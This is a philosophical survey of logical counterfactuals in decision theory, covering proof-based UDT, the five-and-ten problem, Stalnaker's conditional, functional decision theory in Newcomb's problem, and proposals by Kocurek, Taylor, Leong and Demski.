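Other versions of the formula also fail to determine a utility for an impossible act. Lewis's version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it, is U(a) = Σ P(K) u(K & a), where each K is a hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend on its acts. The weights P(K) sum to 1 for every act, but if a is impossible, so is K & a, and the formula does not determine the utility of an impossibility. James Joyce's version moves the probability of worlds where the agent does not do a to nearby worlds where it does. If a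 is impossible, there are no such worlds. Evidential decision theory has a similar problem. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that the probability of an outcome given an act that the agent is certain not to perform is 0/0.

### Choosing by searching for proofs

Soares and Fallenstein try to avoid probabilities altogether. Their procedure, which they call proof-based UDT after Wei Dai's "updateless decision theory", receives a description of the agent's program A() and of an environment E() that contains the agent and computes an outcome. It also has a list of possible actions and a list of outcomes, ordered from best to worst. It then works as follows:

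1. Take the best outcome o.
2. For each action a in turn, check whether Peano Arithmetic (PA) proves "A() = a → E() = o". Return the first action for which it does.
3. If there is no such action, repeat step 2 with the next best outcome.
4. If no outcome yields a proof, return the first action in alphabetical order.

The arrow is the material conditional. In the Prisoner's Dilemma between copies, the procedure starts with outcome 3. If A() cooperates, both players cooperate and the outcome is 2, and if A() defects, both defect and the outcome is 1, so the procedure finds no proof that either action leads to 3. It then moves on to outcome 2, finds a proof that cooperating leads to it, and returns "cooperate". The procedure doesn't need to be given the locations of the copies of A(), because a proof about E() has to account for them.

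No computer could run the procedure, since no algorithm can decide in general whether a proof exists. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want a definition of the best action, and a definition need not be practical. They worry more about an example where the procedure gives the wrong answer. Let High, Med and Low lead to 3, 2 and 1, and let A() be "const Low", a program that always returns Low. Suppose the procedure checks Med before High. PA proves that A() ≠ Med, so by the principle of explosion it also proves "A() = Med → E() = 3". The procedure finds this proof while searching for ways to achieve 3, and returns Med as the best action.

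If the procedure had considered High first, it would have returned High, the correct answer. But the order of the list should make no difference, and the same fault can appear whenever PA proves that a program does not take some action. Soares and Fallenstein take seriously the objection that const Low never had a choice, so there is no best action for the procedure to miss. They ask whether a rock with "Low" written on it would be an agent. But they offered the procedure as a way to identify the best action available to any program it is given, and the objection would require them to say which programs count as agents.

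### When the procedure analyses itself

The fault disappears if A() is the procedure itself, applied to its own description. Such a program exists because, by a theorem of Stephen Kleene's, a program can have access to its own code. Take the same three actions, with Med again first on the list. Suppose PA proved "A() = Med → E() = 3". The procedure would find this proof at its first step and return Med, and PA could verify that it did. PA would then prove that the outcome is 3. But PA can also prove from the description of the environment that Med leads to 2, so it would be inconsistent. If PA is consistent, then, no such proof exists, and the procedure goes on to High, for which it finds a genuine proof.

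The general argument, for which Soares and Fallenstein cite Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, goes like this, assuming that PA proves only truths:

1. Suppose PA proves A() ≠ a for some action a.
2. By explosion, PA proves that A() = a implies the best outcome on the list.
3. So the procedure returns an action while it is still searching for the best outcome. It returns either a or some action b that comes earlier on the list.
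4. It can't return a, because A() ≠ a would then be a false theorem.
5. If it returns b, PA has proved that A() = b implies the best outcome. Since A() = b is true, the best outcome really occurs.

So either the procedure achieves the best outcome on the list, or there is no action that PA proves the procedure avoids, which rules out proofs by explosion. Such proofs can still exist in the first case, but by then the procedure has already made the right choice. If High is first on the list, PA can prove that the procedure returns High, therefore that it does not return Med, and therefore any claim about what follows if it returns Med.

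The result guarantees only the best *provable* outcome. If the environment is random, or contains other agents that search for proofs about what the procedure will do, PA may prove nothing useful about a good action. Even proofs that don't use explosion can lead to a poor result. In a game that Vladimir Slepnev described, a human and the procedure each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers sum to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise, neither receives anything. The human knows the procedure can predict her, so she writes 9. The procedure predicts the 9 and writes 1, its best reply. Soares and Fallenstein find it uncomfortable that the better predictor gets less.

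### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that analyses itself can still go wrong if it searches for proofs in a different way. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that cares only about money and can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. The universe U() returns 5 if A() = 5 and 10 if A() = 10. The agent searches for proofs of sentences of the form "(A() = 5 → U() = x) and (A() = 10 → U() = y)", where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10. If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten.

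If the agent searches for long enough, it takes the five, although we would expect it to take the ten. This happens because of a theorem Martin Löb proved in 1955: if PA proves "if P is provable, then P is true", then PA proves P. Let P be the sentence "if A() = 5, then U() = 5, and if A() = 10, then U() = 0".

1. Suppose P is provable. The agent finds the proof, and since 5 is greater than 0, it takes the five.
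2. P is then true. Its first half is true because the universe returns 5, and its second half is true because "A() = 10" is false.
3. PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves "if P is provable, then P is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
5. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Every step is valid and P is true. The agent leaves the ten dollars because it has proved that taking them would yield nothing, but this is true only because the agent leaves them. More thought will not correct the mistake, since the agent has no false belief to discover.

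The procedure of Soares and Fallenstein looks for the best outcome first, so a proof that the agent avoids an action would make that action seem ideal through a vacuous conditional. Unless the agent had already found another way to the best outcome, it would take the action and refute the proof. In the five-and-ten problem, by contrast, the vacuous conditional makes the ten seem worthless, so the agent avoids it and the conditional stays true.

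Benson-Tilsen shows that an agent's choice can depend on the order in which it searches for proofs. He considers agents that test possible outcomes for each action in a fixed order, record the first one they can prove, and then take the action with the best recorded outcome. An agent that tests 5 first for the five-dollar bill and 0 first for the ten-dollar bill takes the five. He proves that the only order that guarantees the best result, whatever the payoffs, is to test the best outcome first for every action. This has the same effect as a rule Vladimir Nesov suggested, under which the agent first looks for a proof that it will not take some action and, if it finds one, takes that action at once. Benson-Tilsen calls this "playing chicken with the universe" and is not wholly satisfied with it, because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. He also doubts whether an agent that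 could rewrite its code would keep the rule.

Preferring short proofs does not reliably solve the problem. In the simple universe above, the natural proof that ten is better is very short, but the forum post *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* points out that one can add a long calculation to the branch that leads to the better payoff. The natural proof then grows longer because it has to follow the calculation, while the spurious proof ignores that branch and stays about the same length. Demski and Garrabrant argue that uncertainty is not a reliable remedy either, since an agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still reason spuriously about that case.

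### Would Stalnaker's conditional help?

The proofs that mislead these agents depend on the material conditional, which is true whenever its antecedent is false. Stalnaker's conditional is not made true by a false antecedent alone. Suppose a person is going to take the five. "He takes the ten → he gets nothing" is true, because he does not take the ten. "If he took the ten, he would get nothing" is false on Stalnaker's theory, because he gets ten dollars at the closest world where he takes the ten. One might therefore hope to fix the proof-searching agents by replacing → with Stalnaker's >.

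This doesn't work, because their antecedents are claims about what A() returns, and the false ones are mathematically false. Add the theorems of PA to Stalnaker's system C2, so that its rule for inferring □A from a theorem A applies to them, and let A() be const Low again:

1. "A() ≠ Med" is a theorem.
2. So "A() = Med ⊃ E() = 3" is a theorem, by explosion.
3. So "□(A() = Med ⊃ E() = 3)" is a theorem, by the rule.
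4. So "A() = Med > E() = 3" is a theorem, by Stalnaker's axiom (a3), □(A ⊃ B) ⊃ (A > B).

The replacement makes no difference to any of these agents. Steps 2 to 4 turn every provable material conditional into a provable Stalnaker conditional, and axiom (a6), (A > B) ⊃ (A ⊃ B), does the reverse. A proof search would succeed in the same cases, so const Low would still get the answer Med and the agent in the five-and-ten problem would still take the five.

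C2 alone contains no arithmetic, so one could instead treat "A() = Med" as a simple sentence that is false but might have been true. It would then be true in worlds where a program that does nothing but return Low returns Med. These worlds are impossible, and we would have to decide what else is true in them, such as what a copy of the program returns. Soares and Fallenstein raise the same difficulty when they ask which laws of logic a deterministic algorithm would violate if it returned something other than what it returns, and how the violation would affect other algorithms. They are not sure these questions have answers.

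## Ways to supply the missing conditionals or do without them

Functional decision theory (FDT) needs the conditionals that Stalnaker's theory makes trivially true. An agent following FDT considers what would happen if its decision algorithm returned each available act, then performs the act with the best result. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) sets out the theory, and *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) defends it against its rivals. All three authors admit that they have no full account of the conditionals FDT uses.

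### FDT and Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, an agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only that box.

Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, gives a formula for FDT, which in slightly simplified notation is

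U(a) = Σ P(s ‖ δ returns a) V(a, s)

Here s ranges over the possible states of the world, V(a, s) is the value of doing a in state s, δ is the agent's decision algorithm, and P(s ‖ X) is the probability of s on the counterfactual supposition that X. CDT uses the same formula with "the agent does a" in place of "δ returns a".

If δ returned "one box", the predictor would probably have foreseen it, so taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If δ returned "both boxes", the opaque box would probably be empty, so taking both is worth $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000. FDT therefore recommends taking one box. CDT recommends taking both, because the agent's act can't change what is already in the opaque box, and both boxes together hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone.

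Yudkowsky and Soares calculate P(s ‖ δ returns a) from a graph whose arrows show what depends on what. One node stands for the output of the agent's algorithm. To suppose that the output is a, the agent sets this node to a and recalculates everything downstream, including its act and the prediction. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the algorithm could have returned a, so the principle of explosion doesn't affect it.

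But someone has to supply the graph, and although Judea Pearl has shown how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment, Yudkowsky and Soares know of no similar method for arrows that start from a mathematical fact. They call the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossibles the "main drawback of FDT relative to CDT at this time". They consider the difficulty technical, not philosophical, because mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved conjectures, some of which must be false. The comparison helps less than they suggest, because when a mathematician supposes that an open conjecture is false, she may be right for all she knows. An agent that has already worked out what its code returns knows that it won't return anything else.

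### Choosing among impossible worlds

Nolan's semantics allows some counterpossibles to be false, so it can make "if δ returned 'both boxes', the opaque box would be empty" true and "if δ returned 'both boxes', the opaque box would be full" false, or the reverse. Suppose that δ actually returns "one box" and that the predictor makes her prediction by running δ, so the opaque box is full. Here are two impossible worlds where δ returns "both boxes".

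| World | The predictor's run of δ returns | Opaque box | The agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| i | both boxes | empty | $1,000 |
| j | one box | full | $1,001,000 |

The agent actually gets $1,000,000. If i is the closest world where δ returns "both boxes", she does better by taking one box, and if j is the closest, she does better by taking both. World i preserves the rule that two correct runs of one program give the same output, while j preserves the contents of the box. We can't determine which matters more from impossible worlds alone, and if we rank worlds by agreement about particular facts, j is closer and we get CDT's answer. Yudkowsky and Soares require the agent to change everything that depends on her algorithm's output and nothing else. This selects i, but only because they have already decided that the prediction depends on the output and that the agent knows it does.

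The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, raises a similar question about a single algorithm. Suppose FDT returns B in one decision problem and B′ in another. If it had returned A in the first, would it still return B′ in the second? If not, FDT could recommend A in the first problem because of the benefits of a different act in the second. A later critical essay, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, doubts that questions about how other mathematical functions would differ if one of them did have any answers. Yet FDT needs answers even for functions that are only similar to the agent's own, since a "twin" may run a close approximation of the agent's algorithm. *Cheating Death in Damascus* lists a theory of similarity between algorithms among the things FDT still lacks.

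Yudkowsky and Soares reply that CDT is no better off. A deterministic agent can take only one act, so a causal theorist must also imagine something that could not happen. According to the critical essay, however, CDT holds fixed what does not causally depend on the act, which need not include the initial conditions that determined it. The causal theorist can therefore imagine a different act without imagining that the same initial conditions and laws led to it.

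Kocurek doubts that one ranking of impossible worlds or one graph will work for every purpose. He suggests that artificial agents might use ordinary machine learning to find which rankings or graphs earn them the most in typical situations. An agent trained on Newcomb's problem would presumably learn to prefer i to j, because agents that do so usually find the million. But this training would not guarantee good choices in situations unlike those it covered, and Kocurek would prefer an account of how an agent *should* assess a counterpossible.

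### Whether the numbers are still probabilities

Even with a ranking of worlds, the numbers P(s ‖ δ returns a) might not be probabilities. Schwarz points out that an agent who supposes a mathematical falsehood presumably remains certain of elementary facts such as the Peano axioms, some of which entail that the supposition is false. The agent then gives probability 1 to the axioms and probability 0 to the negation of the supposition, which they entail, and no classical probability function allows this. In Kocurek's shorter version, an agent who supposes "A and not A" and gives it probability 1 must also give probability 1 to both A and "not A", but the probability axioms require those two probabilities to add up to 1.

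Kocurek replies that this confuses two meanings of "not". One is the agent's, which can behave strangely under an impossible supposition. The other is the theorist's, which we use to state the axioms of probability. In the theorist's sense, "not A" is true at a world exactly when A isn't true there. Suppose one impossible world, where A and the agent's "not A" are both true, has all the probability. Each then has probability 1. The theorist's "not A" isn't true there, so it has probability 0, and the probability axioms hold. Schwarz's version has a similar answer. The Peano axioms can be true at an impossible world where one of their consequences is false, so over these worlds the Peano axioms don't guarantee the consequence.

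This reply preserves the axioms, but it would also preserve them for Stalnaker's absurd world. If all the probability goes to λ, the weights in Kocurek's formula add up to 1, because the formula counts λ as a single state however many outcomes occur there. The agent still can't use the result, since nothing settles the value of a state where the opaque box is both full and empty. So the agent needs more than coherent probabilities. It must also give its probability to impossible worlds that are orderly enough to evaluate, which again requires choosing among impossible worlds.

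The reply also does not answer another of Schwarz's objections. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that a theorem of James Joyce's, which derives the maximisation of expected utility from constraints on preference and belief, applies to FDT as well as CDT. But the theorem requires that the agent performs an act on the supposition used to evaluate it. If FDT recommended refusing to pay blackmail, a blackmailer who is good at predicting people and threatens only those she expects to pay would probably never make the threat, so the agent would have nothing to refuse. FDT therefore evaluates the refusal mostly by considering situations in which the agent does not refuse.

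### When the algorithm could have been different

Kocurek also argues that FDT often doesn't need counterpossibles. The phrase "the agent's algorithm" can name the particular function the agent actually uses, and what that function returns is a matter of mathematics. But the phrase can also pick out whatever function the agent uses at each world, just as "the winner" picks out different people at worlds where the race ends differently. On this flexible reading, "the agent's algorithm returns 'both boxes'" is contingent, because the agent could have used another algorithm. A vacuist can then accept the whole calculation. At the closest worlds where the agent's algorithm returns "both boxes", the predictor has probably foreseen this and left the opaque box empty, so the agent should take one box.

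Schwarz also asks why FDT doesn't use an ordinary supposition such as "I am the kind of agent who takes one box". Yudkowsky and Soares consider and reject a variant in which the agent asks what would happen if it used a different function. They say that the predictor predicts the function the agent really uses, so the agent would still have to imagine that function behaving like another one. But this follows only if the predictor's task is to predict that particular function. If her task is to predict the agent, she would have studied whatever function the agent had.

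However, the flexible reading does not give FDT's defenders everything they want. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two independently built calculators on opposite sides of the universe, whose answers agree because arithmetic is the same everywhere. Two agents with independent origins could likewise share a decision algorithm and play a Prisoner's Dilemma. If one had used a different algorithm, the other would presumably still have used its actual one. On the flexible reading, supposing that one player acts differently therefore leaves the other's act unchanged, so defecting comes out best, whereas FDT recommends cooperating.

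The flexible reading may also change too much about the agent. Schwarz's *Why would you do that?* describes someone who is afraid of heights and sensibly stays away from a cliff edge. If she had gone to the edge, she presumably would not have been afraid. She may well think it better to be there unafraid than to stay away and be afraid, so a theory that lets her motives vary with the act would wrongly imply that she should go. A defender of the flexible reading could hold the agent's fears and desires fixed and vary only how the agent chooses, but a human's motives may not be neatly separable from how they choose.

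Kocurek says precisely when the flexible reading is unavailable. Let δ name the function the agent actually uses, and let δ̂ pick out the function it uses at each world. The condition, which he calls Counterfactual Robustness, is

P(δ̂ = δ ‖ δ̂ returns a) = P(δ̂ = δ ‖ δ returns a) = 1

In words, the agent is certain that it would still be using δ, whichever of the two algorithms we suppose returned a. This requires the agent to know its algorithm and to hold that knowledge fixed under the supposition. Knowledge alone is not enough, since someone who knows that she came by bus can set that knowledge aside and suppose that she came some other way. Kocurek thinks few people satisfy the condition, though someone might after years of therapy or a series of invasive brain scans. An artificial agent with access to its source code could more plausibly satisfy it.

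Counterfactual Robustness conflicts with Strangeness of Impossibility, the rule that every possible world is closer than any impossible one. Suppose δ returns "one box". It is still possible that δ̂ returns "both boxes", since the agent could have used another function, so under the rule the closest world where δ̂ does so is a possible one. Under Counterfactual Robustness, the closest such world is an impossible one where the agent still uses δ and δ returns "both boxes".

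Vander Laan's "Contradiction!" program involves the same choice, between a possible world where the computer malfunctions and an impossible one where it works properly. Our judgement seems to rely on the impossible world. In his survey, Kocurek adds that "this computer program" clearly refers to the lines of code the student actually wrote, so a flexible reading of the phrase can't explain our judgement. Those who share that judgement have a reason to give up Strangeness of Impossibility, as Nolan and Vander Laan do. Others can keep it and still let the agent suppose directly that δ returns "both boxes". Because that supposition is itself impossible, the rule doesn't forbid using an impossible world to evaluate it.

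### Reinterpreting words instead of adding worlds

An agent that does hold its algorithm fixed needs some account of the impossible supposition. Kocurek and Jerzak's *Counterlogicals as Counterconventionals* gives an account that doesn't use impossible worlds. In 2006 astronomers redefined "planet" so that Pluto no longer counted, partly because they feared having to admit many similar objects. "If Pluto were a planet, many other objects would be planets too" is false if it means that a change in Pluto's orbit would have changed the others, but true if it concerns how we classify things, because then we leave Pluto as it is and change what "planet" means.

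In Kocurek and Jerzak's semantics, a sentence is true or false at a pair (w, c), where w is a possible world and c is a convention that says what each expression means. A > B is true at (w, c) if B is true at all the closest pairs where A is true. The convention can change the meaning of logical words too. It seems false that if the Liar sentence ("this sentence is not true") were both true and not true, the moon would be made of green cheese. They think this is because we tacitly give "not" or "and" a non-classical meaning. If we specify that both words keep their classical meanings, they find the conditional hard to deny. So on their account, conditionals with logically impossible antecedents are all true when meanings stay fixed, as vacuists claim, but some can be false when meanings shift, as non-vacuists claim.

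Kocurek recommends this account for FDT because we already know how to reason about alternative interpretations. He concedes that there are vastly many of them and that context has to determine which are reasonable. Context has to determine even more in Newcomb's problem, because reinterpreting "δ returns 'both boxes'" so that it comes out true doesn't change what is in the opaque box. To find out what the agent would win, we also have to consider a world where the box may have different contents. Kocurek and Jerzak allow both changes at once, as in "if Pluto were a planet, astronomers would be overwhelmed". But the agent then needs to know whether the predictor's machine also prints "both boxes" in the closest such world, and the reinterpretation doesn't settle that. This is the same choice as the one between i and j, but with possible worlds instead of impossible ones.

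### Doing without logical counterfactuals

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor thinks the search for logical counterfactuals starts from a mistake. She imagines a robot that learns its source code is "A" and then does X, although it thought it could do Y. Later it runs A and finds that A returns X. To keep believing that it could have done Y, the robot seems to need a world where A returns Y, but such a world is incoherent. Taylor offers two ways to avoid needing one.

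On what she calls counterfactual nonrealism, there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had done Y. Before choosing, the robot doesn't know what it will do, and it can use material conditionals to work out what follows from each option. This is roughly how the proof-searching procedure chooses, and it carries the same risk of spurious proofs. How an act is evaluated also depends on what someone knows. Once the robot, or anyone else, has worked out what A returns, every material conditional about the other option is vacuously true and can't show whether the robot chose well.

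Taylor now prefers her other proposal, policy-dependent source code. A policy specifies what an agent does after every possible series of observations, and one program can't produce two policies. So if the robot had done Y, it would have had different code and would have read "B" instead of "A". This resembles Kocurek's flexible reading, but Taylor applies it even to an agent that has read its own code. In the five-and-ten problem, a proof that code A takes the five no longer makes the ten look worthless, because the agent believes it would have had different code if it had taken the ten.

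Abram Demski, co-author of *Embedded Agency*, objects that the most likely world where the agent has different code may be very unlike ours. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between left and right, and left has always paid 10 while right would pay only 5. An agent that goes right despite this history must have unusual code, and the worlds that produce such code may be ones where right usually pays 100. The agent would then go right and get 5. Taylor replies that logical counterfactuals require us to imagine something even stranger, that a program built to maximise its reward goes right when left obviously pays more. Even if that is true, it doesn't answer Demski's objection that rewards in a very different world are irrelevant to this choice. One could reduce the difference between the worlds by imagining code exactly like A except for this one choice. But something in the process that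 produced the code would still have to be different, and Taylor has not worked out how far the changes should spread.

In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, Chris Leong (2019) wants every scenario the agent considers to be consistent. He replaces a function f that returns a with a similar function f′ that returns b, rather than supposing that f itself returns b. He makes this replacement wherever f appears, including in the predictor. Often the agent must first erase some of what it knows. In the five-and-ten problem, taking the ten is the only action that an agent can consistently imagine if it knows it maximises its payoff. Leong has the agent forget that it maximises its payoff and consider every strategy of taking the five with some probability p. The expected payoff is 5p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 5p, which is highest when p = 0, so the agent takes the ten without imagining anything impossible.

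The method is more controversial in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent and the agent can see the million. Leong erases this observation along with the agent's knowledge of what it will do. That leaves agents who take one box and find the million and agents who take both and find only $1,000, so he recommends taking one box. A causal theorist will object that the agent has no reason to forget money it can see. Leong describes his scheme as informal, and he has not yet said how similar f′ must be to f or given a general rule for what to erase. Different erasures can lead to different recommendations, so such a rule would have to determine much of what a ranking of impossible worlds was supposed to determine.

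### Conditionals for speech and conditionals for action

Demski distinguishes two projects that people tend to conflate under the word "counterfactual". Stalnaker and other philosophers of language want to explain how people use conditionals in speech. Demski thinks we can usually understand such conditionals as conditional probabilities judged from another point of view, such as our own at an earlier time. "If it had rained, we would not have come" is reasonable because, before we set out, we thought it unlikely that we would come if it rained. Decision theorists want conditionals that help an agent choose well, and these may have to meet different requirements.

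If Demski is right, vacuism about English has no consequences for decision theory. Someone may hold that "if δ returned 'both boxes', the moon would be made of cheese" is true in English and still design an agent that uses another conditional to choose. Schwarz, who rejects FDT, similarly advises Yudkowsky and Soares to drop their claims about what would happen if the agent performed an act, because the amount of money agents make is not evidence about what an English sentence means.

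If agreement with ordinary speech doesn't make a conditional correct for use in choosing, it is hard to say what does. Demski suggests leaving these conditionals almost entirely to the agent's beliefs, as long as an agent that accepts both A and "if A, B" also accepts B. This rule restricts only conditionals about acts the agent actually performs, so an agent that always takes the five can believe "if I took the ten, I would get nothing" without breaking it. Demski also wants the value of each act to agree almost always with its evidential value, which is based on conditional probability. He proposes to treat conditional probability as basic instead of defining it as a ratio, so that it can be defined even for an act the agent is certain not to perform. But this doesn't determine what that probability should be, and an agent that knows its own output needs such a probability for every act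 it does not return.
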